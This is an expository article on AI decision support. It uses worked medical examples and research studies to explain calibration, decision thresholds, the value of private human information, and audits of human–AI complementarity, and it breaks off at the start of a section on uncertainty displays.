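# Designing AI decision support so that people can judge its reliability and add information the model lacks

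## Background: the decision, the model's estimate and what only the person knows

AI decision support is software that gives a person an estimate or recommendation about a case and leaves the choice to that person. A radiologist reads a scan alongside a model's estimated probability of cancer, a judge sets bail with a risk score in the file, and a planner adjusts a program's sales forecast. Organizations often keep a person in charge for liability reasons, however accurate the model is, so the quality of the decision depends a good deal on how that person uses the model's output.

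Using a model's estimate to make a decision is hard for two reasons. The person has to judge how far to trust the uncertainty the model reports, and may also know something about the case that the model wasn't given, such as how the patient looked walking in, how the defendant behaved in court, or what a supplier said on the phone about a late shipment. These difficulties are connected because nobody can tell how far to follow an estimate without some idea of what went into it. Statistical decision theory, which goes back to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s, lets us state both difficulties exactly.

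### The pieces of a decision

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a telehealth doctor looking at a patient's photograph of a skin condition. The doctor faces a *decision problem*, made up of an unknown state of the world (the true condition), a set of possible actions (the available diagnoses, perhaps with the option of gathering more evidence at some cost), and a loss for each pairing of action and state. A *signal* is any possible evidence about the state that the doctor observes before deciding, such as the photograph, the model's score or the patient's manner. *Private information* means the signals that the person has and the model lacks.

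Signals are useful because they are statistically related to states. The joint probability p(v, s) is how often signal v and state s occur together. Dividing it by the overall frequency of v gives the *posterior probability* p(s | v), the probability of the state given the signal. An ideal decision-maker knows all these frequencies, works out the posterior in every case and picks the action with the smallest expected loss. The average loss of this decision-maker is the *rational benchmark*, and nobody with the same signals can do better on average. The *value of information* in a signal is how much the benchmark loss falls when the ideal decision-maker also gets that signal. Without any signal, the best policy is to take the same action for everyone, chosen from the base rates.

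Hullman and colleagues give two reasons not to judge decisions by counting how often people turn out to be right, although this is simpler and many experiments do it. First, a decision can be good on the evidence and still turn out wrong. A doctor may correctly see from a photograph that melanoma is the most likely diagnosis, and the patient may turn out to have psoriasis. Second, counting correct answers treats all errors alike, although a missed melanoma does far more harm than an unnecessary follow-up.

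*Complementarity* means that a person and a model together do better than either alone. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) note that there is potential for it whenever the person has information the model lacks. A real person may not achieve all of that potential, because the information's value to an ideal decision-maker is an upper limit on what a real person could gain from it.

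### From losses to a threshold

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. Not treating a patient who has the disease gives a loss of 6, treating a healthy patient gives a loss of 4, and the two correct choices give no loss. If the probability of disease is p, the expected loss is 6p without treatment and 4(1 − p) with it. Treatment is the better choice when 6p is larger than 4(1 − p), which happens when p is above 0.4.

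Physicians know this calculation as the threshold model of Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. With B = 6 and H = 4, the formula again gives 0.4. Only the ratio matters, so losses of 60 and 40 would lead to the same decisions. The rule also applies outside medicine. Guo and colleagues illustrate their framework with the decision to carry an umbrella. Getting wet is a loss of 100 and carrying the umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 50, so one should take it whenever the chance of rain exceeds a third.

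*Decision curve analysis revisited* points out that the ratio of losses is usually subjective and differs between clinicians and between patients. Two doctors can therefore see the same probability and rightly make different decisions. A display that recommends "treat" has somebody's weighing of the losses built into it, whereas a display that gives a probability lets users weigh the losses themselves.

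The formula assumes that the probability and the losses do not depend on the same event, but Djulbegovic and colleagues show that this assumption often fails in medicine. For instance, a recurrent blood clot is both what doctors diagnose and what the drug should prevent, so an analyst can mistakenly count it in both the probability and the loss. They avoid this by taking the underlying condition as certain and comparing the patient's risk of the event with the treatment's harm divided by its relative risk reduction. If a drug prevents 80% of recurrences and its harm is 0.02 on the same scale, it is worth giving when the risk is above 0.025. The worked example below avoids the problem by assuming that the patient either already has the disease or does not.

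### What calibration guarantees

A model is *calibrated* if the event it predicts happens in a fraction p of the cases to which it assigns probability p. For example, of all the patients to whom a calibrated model assigns a 0.30 probability of having a disease, 30% have it.

Calibration is very useful to someone who decides from the score alone. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves that acting on a calibrated probability as if it were the true posterior is optimal among all policies that use only that probability. The proof groups cases by score. Within each group, the actual frequency of disease equals the score, so the expected loss computed from the score equals the group's true average loss, and the same action minimizes both. The argument works for any loss function, which is why *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025)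 describes calibration as a guarantee to every downstream decision-maker, whatever their stakes. Calibration also lets users forecast their own average loss before they start.

Simeone notes that the calibration guarantee holds on average over the cases that share a score, not for each case, and that a calibrated model need not be informative. For example, if 16% of patients have the disease, a model that assigns 0.16 to every patient is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the doctor identify who is ill.

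Perfect calibration is also an idealization. A neural network's raw confidence values often don't match real frequencies, and estimating the mismatch takes data. The following example assumes perfect calibration so that a badly fitted model can't be the cause of what goes wrong.

### The bedside sign

The losses are again 6 and 4, and the threshold is 0.4. A calibrated model gives half the doctor's patients a score of 0.30 and the other half 0.02, so 16% of patients have the disease. The doctor can also see a sign at the bedside that nobody records, such as a certain unwell look. It appears in 70% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. The sign is independent of the score given the disease, meaning that among patients with the same disease status, it is equally common at both scores.

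For 1,000 patients the numbers come out as follows.

| Score | Sign | Patients | Sick | Healthy | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | present | 140 | 105 | 35 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | absent | 360 | 45 | 315 | 0.125 |
| 0.02 | present | 56 | 7 | 49 | 0.125 |
| 0.02 | absent | 444 | 3 | 441 | 0.007 |

Odds give a quick check. The sign is seven times as common in the sick as in the healthy, so seeing it multiplies the odds of disease by 7. A score of 0.30 means odds of 3 to 7, which become 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. Not seeing the sign multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.9, or one third, so 3 to 7 becomes 1 to 7, a probability of 0.125.

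Someone who follows the model alone treats nobody, because both scores are below 0.4. All 160 sick patients go untreated, at a loss of 960 per 1,000 patients, or 0.96 per patient.

The doctor who ignores the model and relies on the sign treats the 196 patients who show it. Of these, 112 have the disease, a probability of 0.57, compared with 0.06 among the rest. This doctor misses 48 sick patients and treats 84 healthy ones, for a loss of 48 × 6 + 84 × 4 = 624, or 0.624 per patient.

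A doctor who uses both signals well treats only the 140 patients who have the higher score and also show the sign. The doctor misses 55 sick patients and treats 35 healthy ones, which gives 55 × 6 + 35 × 4 = 470, or 0.47 per patient. The doctor and the model together do better than either alone, which is called complementarity.

| Signals used | Sick patients missed | Healthy patients treated | Loss per patient |
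|---|---|---|---|
| None, or the score alone | 160 | 0 | 0.96 |
| The sign alone | 48 | 84 | 0.624 |
| Score and sign | 55 | 35 | 0.47 |

The model alone has no value for this decision. Its loss is the same as that of a doctor with no signal, who would also treat nobody at a base rate of 16%. But once the doctor has the sign, adding the score lowers the loss by a further 0.154, because the doctor stops treating patients who show the sign but have a score of 0.02. Of these patients, 49 are healthy and seven are sick. Not treating the healthy ones reduces the total loss by 196, while not treating the sick ones increases it by 42. Anyone who judged the combination by missed disease alone would conclude that the model had made the doctor worse.

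A model's value also depends on the losses. If the loss from a missed disease doubles to 12, the threshold drops to 0.25, so patients with a score of 0.30 should now be treated. The model's value by itself rises from zero to 0.40 per patient, even though its calibration hasn't changed.

The score of 0.30 is right on average, since 150 of the 500 patients with that score are sick. But no individual patient has a 0.30 probability of disease. The probability is 0.75 for those who show the sign and 0.125 for those who don't. A doctor who accepts the calibrated score leaves the 140 patients with the sign untreated, although three quarters of them are sick.

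Hullman and colleagues consider a model that is calibrated over its inputs, X, and a person who sees both X and private features, W. The person needs the probability of the outcome given both X and W, but calibration over X does not constrain how outcomes vary with W. The harm is greatest when W completely reveals the state and X carries no information about it. Even then, the model can be perfectly calibrated by reporting the base rate. A designer can correct the probability by making it hold given both the model's and the person's signals, but must first find out what the person knows.

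Real bedside signs are weaker than this one. In *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value of General Practitioners' Gut Feelings*, Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues (2022) asked 155 Spanish general practitioners to fill in a questionnaire after consultations with 1,487 patients, then checked the records for new diagnoses. Doctors felt a "sense of alarm" in 22% of consultations. They had felt it for 59% of the patients who were diagnosed with cancer or another serious disease within two months (the sensitivity), and had not felt it for 79% of those who were not (the specificity).

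If those rates replace the invented sign in the example, alarm raises the probability of disease from 0.16 to about 0.35 for a doctor without the model. That is still below the threshold, so the doctor treats nobody and loses 0.96 per patient, as the model alone does. When the model's score is 0.30, alarm raises the probability to about 0.55, and treating those patients reduces the loss to about 0.71 per patient. Neither signal reduces the loss on its own, but together they reduce it by about a quarter.

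That calculation assumes that the alarm is independent of the score, but in practice the alarm would partly reflect information a model already has. Doctors felt alarm more often with older patients and with those who had a symptom associated with cancer. Still, when Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, symptoms and the type and length of the visit, the odds ratio for serious disease fell only from 5.6 to 5.3. A model with the full medical record might account for more of the association. The study may also overstate how well alarm predicts disease, because doctors ordered more tests after feeling alarm, and more testing leads to more diagnoses.

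### When the person knows nothing extra

The situation is different if the doctor has no bedside sign. A large literature on "clinical versus statistical prediction" deals with roughly this case. It takes its name from a 1954 book by the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who asked whether a specialist's informal judgment or a statistical rule makes better forecasts from the same data. Examples include forecasting whether a prisoner will break parole or whether a patient will respond to shock therapy.

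Formulas have usually predicted as well as experts or better. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report a meta-analysis of 136 studies in medicine, psychology, education, criminal justice and other fields. They counted a study as favoring one side only if the difference was large enough to matter in practice, such as a hit rate of 60% against 50%. Of the studies, 64 favored the formula, 64 were about equal and 8 favored the clinicians. Those eight had no subject or profession in common, and neither training nor experience made much difference to how well clinicians did compared with the formula.

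Recht (2025) argues in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that this result holds almost by definition. Suppose that a share q of the people with identical recorded data x has the outcome. If the examiner judges predictions by their average score, and everyone with the same x must get the same prediction, then the best prediction depends only on q and the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, the squared difference between prediction and outcome, the best prediction is q. A statistical rule estimates q directly by counting past cases, so a clinician can at most match it.

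Where these conditions hold, Hullman and colleagues expect automation to produce the best decisions. If the organization still insists on having a doctor in charge, the remaining task is to help the doctor see that following the model is in everyone's interest.

Calibration alone doesn't make following the model the best choice, even if the doctor has no private information, because a calibrated model may leave out useful information in the data available to both. In the extreme case, the model reports the base rate for every patient, and any doctor who reads the chart could improve on it. For following the model to be best, it must also use the useful information in the shared data, and the future must resemble the past. Recht notes that statistical rules quickly become outdated, and that medical risk scores may stay in use for decades although they lose their validity within years.

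### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the standard example of an exception, where a person is right to ignore a statistical prediction. Suppose an actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly ignore the table and put the probability that he goes near zero.

Recht's derivation requires that people with the same recorded data get the same prediction, and this requirement fails when someone knows something the data leave out. Someone who has seen the plaster cast can tell apart two Fridays that look identical in the table, and a doctor who has seen the bedside sign can tell apart two patients with a score of 0.30. No learning algorithm can recover information that is missing from the data. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) offers this as one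 explanation of why human judgment still plays a central part in high-stakes prediction seventy years after Meehl's book.

The broken leg is an easy case, though, because it settles the question without anyone having to weigh it against the 90%. The bedside sign is probably the more common kind of private information, and it is harder to use because it should change the decision at a score of 0.30 but not at 0.02.

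The cue must also be absent from the model. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) includes this requirement in the definition and warns that a forecaster who corrects for something already in the model counts it twice. If the score of 0.30 already accounted for the bedside sign, the probability would be 0.30 and the right choice would be not to treat, at an expected loss of 1.8. A doctor who multiplied the odds by 7 to account for the sign again would get 0.75 and treat, at an expected loss of 2.8. This adjustment improves the decision only if the model left the sign out, so the doctor needs to know what the model used before making it.

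Private information can't harm an ideal decision-maker, who would ignore a useless signal. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) derives a design rule from this: when predictions are scored by squared error, a designer who doesn't know what private information the user has should plan for a user who has none, since that is the worst case. The rule applies only to users who handle every signal correctly.

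Older studies of real people are less encouraging than the broken leg example. Grove and Meehl point out that in most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had all the data that went into the formula and more, yet still did no better. In a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, college counselors predicted freshmen's grades from test scores, school records, personality and interest inventories, an eight-page personal form and an interview. A formula using only one aptitude score and the high school record was as accurate as the counselors for women and more accurate for men.

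Meehl did not deny that clinicians could spot broken legs, but he argued that their claims to have spotted one need checking like any other forecast, by recording the guesses they make when they say a case is different and counting how often they are right. He also did not want to abolish clinical judgment. According to Recht, readers have persistently misunderstood him on this point, although he addressed it soon after the book in *When shall we use our heads instead of the formula?* (1958; first published 1957).

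These studies are weaker evidence against the value of private information than they first appear. They compare the clinician with the formula, so they do not measure how much the clinician's extra knowledge would improve the formula if someone added it. The doctor with the bedside sign might have weighed it badly enough to do worse than the model, but the sign would have been just as valuable. One of the early studies that Grove and Meehl describe is consistent with this. Wittman's 1941 scale for predicting the outcome of electroshock therapy included vague, impressionistic ratings, similar to the inferences psychiatrists made in their daily work. A fixed formula added up the ratings and correctly classified 90% of the patients who went into remission, compared with 52% for the psychiatric staff.

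Some recent evidence suggests that certain people use private information well without help. The review *Man and machine* (2026) describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. The researchers gathered extra details from the case reports, such as homelessness, aggravating circumstances and the pretrial officer's advice, and trained a model on them to predict each judge's decisions. These details improved the predictions for the judges who beat the algorithm and worsened them for the others. The better judges seem to have picked out relevant signals, though with so few judges this is only suggestive. Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which human–AI teams did worse, on average, than either the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

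## Checking whether the person has information the model lacks

It takes time to collect a person's observations, such as what a doctor notices at the bedside, and to build software that uses them. A designer should first check whether the person has information the model lacks and whether it would improve any decisions. Records of past cases are often enough for this, if they show what the person decided, what the model predicted and what turned out to be true.

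### What one signal adds to another

Let R(V) be the rational benchmark with signal V, and R(∅) the benchmark with no signal. The value of V alone is R(∅) − R(V). For someone who already has another signal W, V adds R(W) − R(V, W). Neither quantity can be negative.

The losses already worked out for the bedside example give these values for the score and the sign.

| Signal | Value alone | Extra value given the other signal |
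|---|---|---|
| The model's score | 0.96 − 0.96 = 0 | 0.624 − 0.47 = 0.154 |
| The doctor's sign | 0.96 − 0.624 = 0.336 | 0.96 − 0.47 = 0.49 |

Used alone, the score never changes the treatment decision because it never crosses the threshold of 0.4, so a designer who tested each signal separately would have thrown out a useful model.

Guo and colleagues give an extreme case in which each of two signals is a fair coin toss and the state is whether the tosses differ. The two tosses together determine the state, although neither gives any information about it alone. Guo and colleagues divide the credit between signals using the Shapley value, which averages a signal's contribution over every order in which the signals could arrive. In the bedside example, the Shapley value is 0.077 for the score and 0.413 for the sign, which add up to the full 0.49.

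One can also calculate the doctor's 0.49 patient by patient. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, define *boundary regret* as the extra expected loss from keeping the model's preferred action, rather than switching to the best one, once the person's signal is known. They prove that its average equals the value of consulting the person, and they checked the proof in Lean, a computer proof-checker. For a patient with a score of 0.30 and the sign, not treating has an expected loss of 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 and treating has one of 0.25 × 4 = 1, so the regret is 3.5. These patients make up 14% of the total, so they contribute 0.14 × 3.5 = 0.49 to the average. For patients with a score of 0.02, the sign raises the probability of disease about sixfold, to 0.125, but the regret is zero because 0.125 is still below the 0.4 threshold for treatment.

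The sign's value depends on the losses, just as the score's does. If the treatment were a dangerous operation, with a loss of 24 for treating a healthy patient instead of 4, the threshold for treating would be a 0.8 probability of disease. No combination of score and sign gives a probability that high, so the sign would have no value, although it would predict disease as well as before. The designer therefore has to settle the losses before starting the audit.

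### Estimating the extra value from past cases

In practice nobody knows the true frequencies, so Guo and colleagues estimate the extra value from data. They call it the *agent-complementary information value* (ACIV), where the agent can be a person, a model or a team. They use payoffs instead of losses, which only reverses the sign.

Their method treats the person's decisions as a signal. The reasoning is that any information people use should eventually show up as variation in what they decide, so the auditor doesn't need a list of everything the doctor noticed. For each past case, the auditor needs the signal under test, the decision the person made without it, and the true state. The procedure is then:

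1. Fit a predictor of the state from the person's decision alone.
2. Fit a second predictor from the decision and the signal together.
3. In every case, choose the action with the best expected payoff under each predictor.
4. Score both actions against what really happened and take the difference.
5. Average the differences over all cases.

Suppose the doctor in the example had treated exactly those patients who showed the sign. The first predictor would estimate a 57% probability of disease for treated patients and 6% for the others, and its best actions would match the doctor's. The second would estimate a probability of only 12.5% for a patient whom the doctor treated and whose score was 0.02, so its best action would be not to treat that patient. The average difference would be 0.154. To measure what the doctor adds to the model, the auditor would swap their roles and get 0.49.

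ACIV is an average over all cases. For single cases, Guo and colleagues define an instance-level version, ILIV, which averages the gain over only the cases that share a particular value of the signal. A score of 0.30 has an ILIV of zero for this doctor, who would still treat only the patients with the sign. A score of 0.02 has an ILIV of about 0.31 per patient. This model can therefore improve this doctor's decisions only when it gives a low score.

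### Highlighting what people have not used

Guo and colleagues also use ILIV to explain a model's predictions. SHAP, a common explanation method, divides the gap between a prediction and the average prediction among the input features according to how far each one moves the result. But a feature can move the prediction a lot even if the person has already taken it into account. The ILIV-SHAP variant instead divides up the prediction's complementary value. For each subset of features, it calculates the model's average prediction given only those features, then how much knowing that prediction would improve on the best decision available from the person's judgment alone. Features that contribute a lot to this improvement get high scores.

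They tested both ideas with 421 people on the crowdsourcing site Prolific, who guessed the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with a model's prediction. Everyone saw six features of each house, but the experimenters had relabeled two of them (the year of remodeling and the quality of materials) as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled their values so that people could hardly interpret them. One model used all six features, with noise added to reduce its accuracy, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The models had almost the same average error (14.3% and 14.5%), but the six-feature model's ACIV was more than twice as high (4.61% against 2.00%, measured in percentage error).

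The table shows how many percentage points people's average error fell once they had the model's help.

| Explanation | Six-feature model | Four-feature model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| SHAP values | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| SHAP values with ILIV-SHAP highlights | 6.94 | 5.31 |

With the six-feature model, the highlights improved people's guesses by about one point more than SHAP alone, a statistically significant difference. With the four-feature model, people who saw the highlights improved by about one point less than those who saw no explanation. Highlighting unused information seems to help only when the model itself has enough information.

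The results give weaker support for using ACIV to choose between models. Across all three explanation conditions, the six-feature model, which had the higher ACIV, reduced error by 6.24 points and the other model by 5.96, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.555). Without highlights, the model with the lower ACIV did slightly better, so people did not benefit from the six-feature model's additional information just by seeing its predictions. The experimenters also created the information gap themselves by disguising two features, and they describe the study as a proof of concept.

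Guo and colleagues found a similar gap between potential and actual gains in existing data from 1,088 people who judged art, sarcasm, cities and census records with a model's advice. ACIV was highest for art, where advice also reduced people's squared error the most. But ACIV was lowest for cities, yet people improved more than twice as much there as on census records. The improvements were between 12% and 37% of the ACIV, so a designer should treat the audit's result as an upper limit on improvement.

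### Chest X-rays and deepfakes

Guo and colleagues also used the framework to find unused information in real decisions. They compared radiologists' written reports with five image models that predict heart dysfunction from chest X-rays, and used blood tests as the ground truth. They measured the total information value of the reports and all five models' predictions combined. Each model's predictions contained information missing from the reports, worth at least 20% of this total, and the reports also added information to each model's predictions.

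Hospitals and patients weigh errors differently, so Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison at many closely spaced decision thresholds. One model, VisionTransformer, had the most complementary information at every threshold, so a hospital could prefer it without first deciding how to weigh the errors. Often, though, each of two models will be better at some thresholds.

The analysis probably understates what the radiologists knew. A rule-based program reduced each report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain" and discarded any more specific detail. Radiologists also do not write reports to predict a blood test.

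In a second analysis, 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, first alone and then with the prediction of a model that was right about 65% of the time. Their initial judgments contained about 15% of the available information value, and the model's predictions contained about 65%. Their revised judgments contained only about 30%. An ideal decision-maker with the same initial judgments and predictions would have reached at least 65%, so most of the loss came from how people combined the two.

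The auditors then looked at which visible features the people and the model had each missed. Considering whether a face flickered would have improved the people's judgments more than the model's, so people were underusing that feature. Considering whether someone with dark skin was present would have improved the model's judgments more, which suggests that people were already relying on it. Seeing the model's prediction hardly changed which features people underused. A designer could point out the flicker to people, which would give them more specific help than showing another probability.

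### Testing experts on cases that look alike

An earlier paper, *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023), tests for private information without estimating its value. The test starts by assuming that the expert has none, which would mean that the expert's judgment is unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded data. The auditor pairs cases whose recorded data are identical or nearly identical, swaps the expert's two judgments within each pair with probability one half, and measures how many errors the shuffled judgments make. After repeating this many times, the auditor checks how often the shuffled judgments did at least as well as the real ones. If they almost never did, the expert must have told apart cases that look the same in the data.

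An expert can have information the algorithm lacks even when the expert is less accurate. Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, whom emergency-room doctors either admitted or discharged. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score, adds up points for measurements such as hemoglobin and blood pressure. The doctors admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% of all the patients turned out to need it, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and would have caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with 99% for the doctors.

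Yet the doctors knew something that was missing from the score. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two, a split that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials. The doctors may have known which patients were taking blood thinners, which make bleeding worse but are not included in the score.

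In the other 956 pairs the swap made no difference, because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. The test is therefore good evidence that private information exists, but little evidence of how much there is or which patients it concerns. Checking each group of identical patients separately does not help much. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* later showed that 2,893 of these patients fall into 669 such groups, most of which contain only a handful of people, so some groups will look promising by luck.

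Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, deal with this by forming larger groups. The analyst first chooses a class of models that would be realistic to use. An algorithm then divides the cases into subsets within which no model in the class has much predictive power, even though the cases may differ in their data. Specifically, the covariance between any model's prediction and the outcome within each subset is at most a small number α. The analyst then fits a simple regression of the outcome on the expert's judgment in each subset.

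Alur and colleagues prove that this regression has a lower squared error than every model in the class, by at least four times the squared covariance between judgment and outcome, less 2α. The factor is four because a judgment between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most a quarter. In the bedside example, patients with the same score form a subset. Where the score is 0.30, the covariance between sign and disease is 0.126, so the guaranteed improvement is 4 × 0.126² ≈ 0.064. The squared error actually falls by 0.079, from 0.210 to 0.131. Where the score is 0.02, the guaranteed improvement is below 0.001. The method identifies the patients for whom the doctor's observation improves the prediction, and gives the judgment no weight where it is unrelated to the outcome.

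*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* applied the method to the bleeding patients and reduced the 669 groups to seven subsets. Doctors' decisions still contained information that simple decision trees could not extract from the data. But when the analysts added those decisions to the predictions for 724 new patients, the mean squared error fell only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance.

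Following the doctors only in some subsets looked more promising. In each of the seven subsets, a hospital could admit everyone, discharge everyone or follow the doctor, which gives 2,187 possible policies. One policy followed the doctor in a single subset and automated 86% of decisions. Under it, 97.4% of the patients who needed admission were admitted, as were 53.6% of those who did not need it. The doctors admitted 77.0% of the patients who did not need it. Clinical guidelines call for admitting at least 99% of the patients who need it, so a hospital could not adopt this policy as it stands. The analysts also compared all the policies on the same 724 patients, so the best results are probably due in part to luck.

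### Expertise that would not change the decision

Alur and colleagues compared eight leading algorithms for reading chest X-rays with three radiologists on 500 images, checking for signs of a collapsed lung. On average, the radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But all eight algorithms reported a collapse for the same 148 patients, nearly 30% of the sample, and in this group the radiologists did better on a standard measure of correlation with the truth. One radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the healthy patients in the group, while the algorithms cleared none.

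The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they had no private information. But they got information from the image that the algorithms had missed, which also counts as complementary. A designer might respond by improving the model, but that would not work for information only the doctor can see.

It is less clear whether the radiologists' readings are useful for a decision. The reported rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but also cleared 17 of the 106, so a patient this radiologist clears still has a 17/35, or 0.49, probability of a collapsed lung. With the losses from the bedside example and a threshold of 0.4, the right decision would be to treat that patient anyway. Negative readings from the other two radiologists leave probabilities of 0.59 and 0.47, which are also above the threshold. Consulting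 any one of the three about these patients therefore has no value at that threshold, because it would not change the decision to treat.

Shah and colleagues studied this with five radiologists and five findings from the same public collection of X-rays, which gave 25 combinations. For each one, they measured how much the radiologist's reading improved the model's predictions and how much it improved decisions. When false alarms and misses were equally bad, the average correlation between the two improvements was 0.48. When a false alarm was five times as bad as a miss, the reading had no decision value in 18 of the 25 combinations, and the correlation among the other seven was slightly negative. Even in the tenth of cases where the radiologist and the model disagreed most, the reading had no decision value 97.4% of the time.

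This affects which cases an organization should send to a person. With equal losses and time to review a tenth of the cases, selecting cases by how much the radiologist was likely to improve the prediction achieved about half the gain of selecting them by expected boundary regret. Both X-ray studies used the majority vote of other radiologists looking at the same images as the correct answer, so some of the measured expertise may be agreement among colleagues.

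### Finding unused signals in text

The missing information is often in a report or a set of notes that the model never read. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) train a language model to pick out the parts of such a text that add something to an existing recommendation, using complementary value as the training reward.

First, an untrained language model lists the findings in each text, such as "enlarged heart", and marks which texts contain each one. A regression then estimates how the outcome depends on these findings together with the recommendation. For every training case, the method selects the smallest set of findings that improves the decision most, and the language model learns to produce that set. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the model in proportion to the improvement. The model gets no reward for findings not in the text and a full reward for reporting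 nothing when there is nothing to add.

The researchers first checked the method on data where they knew the answer. They built a recommendation that ignored two findings, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them, and tested whether ComplLLM would recover both from radiology reports. Its F1 score was 0.67, where 1 is perfect. The same language model without the training scored 0.42.

In the main human study, 232 people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. The recommendation they saw came from one demographic group of annotators, and the correct answer was the majority view of all annotators. People were right 49.8% of the time with the recommendation alone and 60.9% with ComplLLM's findings added. When they instead saw a stronger model's direct prediction, they were right only 48.2% of the time, although that prediction contained more information than the findings did.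 People apparently could use reasons they could check against the conversation, but not a second verdict. The baseline was low, however, because people with the recommendation alone did no better than chance.

These findings are useful because they help real readers notice what matters. An ideal decision-maker who had already read the text would gain nothing from them. The findings seem to help language models in the same way. A model that judged whether a conference had accepted a paper was right 76.6% of the time with the paper and its human reviews, and 78.9% when it also had ComplLLM's findings from those reviews.

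Two physicians who looked at ComplLLM's findings for a few heart patients mostly found them sensible, but one noticed that it had missed a patient's relevant history of heart problems. The method also discards findings that occur too rarely for a reliable estimate, and these include the unusual facts that most justify overruling a model. It can only find information that somebody wrote down, so it would miss a bedside sign that nobody recorded.

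### Where the audit fails

Small samples are the most common problem. In the bedside example, adding the score changes the decision for only 56 patients in 1,000. Even if both predictors were perfect, the estimate of 0.154 would have a margin of error of about ±0.20 with 100 past cases, so the auditor could not tell whether the model adds anything. With 1,000 cases, the margin shrinks to about ±0.06. A hospital that sees the disease once a month may never collect enough outcomes.

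Fitted predictors introduce further errors. A predictor with more inputs always has more room to fit chance patterns in the data, so the signal being tested can seem valuable when it is not. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating the predictors on cases they were not fitted to and checking their calibration. On one set of chest X-ray data, their estimate of the total information value also varied with the predictor, from 0.076 with a neural network to 0.086 with linear regression and 0.108 with gradient boosting. They prove that miscalibration can hide at most twice the calibration error times the range of payoffs. For the linear regression, that limit was 0.078, nearly as large as the estimate, so the limit offers little reassurance.

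Errors in the estimated probabilities can also make an expert's information appear valuable when it isn't. Shah and colleagues simulated experts whose information could never change the best action, then moderately distorted these probabilities. The audit reported a positive value in 23% to 40% of cases.

Sometimes the outcome is visible only after certain decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases them. If treatment in the bedside example hid whether the patient was ill, the auditor would see outcomes only for patients without the sign and could not compare them with the rest. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the problem is worse when the decision-maker sees more than the records contain. The data may then support only a range of possible answers. To get a single answer, the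 analyst can assume that outcomes are missing at random among cases with the same recorded data. But a judge with useful private information releases the safer defendants, so this assumption rules out the information the audit is meant to detect. The emergency-room study largely avoided the problem because its records showed whether discharged patients came back, and because different doctors decided on treatment after admission.

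Decisions can also change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapts the test of Alur and colleagues to college advising at Georgia State University, where software flags at-risk students for advisors. Five types of intervention passed the test, and the researchers estimate that about two in three interventions were plausibly targeted with knowledge the software lacked. The advisors' notes, which often mention money troubles and personal circumstances, support this. But an advisor who recommended career counseling only to students who were going to do well anyway would also pass, even if the counseling had no effect. The researchers prove that observational data alone cannot establish that advisors target their help well, so designers need an experiment when decisions can change the outcome.

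Finally, people may have information that never affects their decisions. ACIV can miss this information because it uses decisions as a stand-in for what people know, and *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) does the same to estimate the value of explanations. With the losses from the bedside example, the Spanish doctors' "sense of alarm" alone would never lead them to treat. Their past decisions would all be the same, so the audit would value their information at zero, even though the alarm is valuable in combination with the model's score. The emergency-room doctors, who admitted 86% of their patients, may also have known more about who was safe to send home than their decisions showed. An auditor can find such information by asking doctors to record their alarm, or their own probability estimate, for each patient before the outcome is known.

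## Choosing how to show uncertainty: probabilities, prediction sets and other displays

If the audit finds that the model can improve the person's decisions, the designer next has to choose how to show its output. In the bedside example, the probability of disease was enough because the doctor only had to decide whether to treat and could update the probability after seeing the sign.

A single probability is less useful when there are many possible answers. A telehealth doctor looking at a photograph of a rash may have a hundred conditions to consider, and the probability of the most likely one doesn't show what else the rash could be. Ideally, the display would give a calibrated probability for every condition, but Hullman and colleagues point out that the amount of data this requires grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Neural networks produce a confidence value for every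 answer (*softmax* values, which add up to one), but these are often badly calibrated.

Designers therefore use several other displays.

| Display | What the person sees | What the person can do with it |
|---|---|---|
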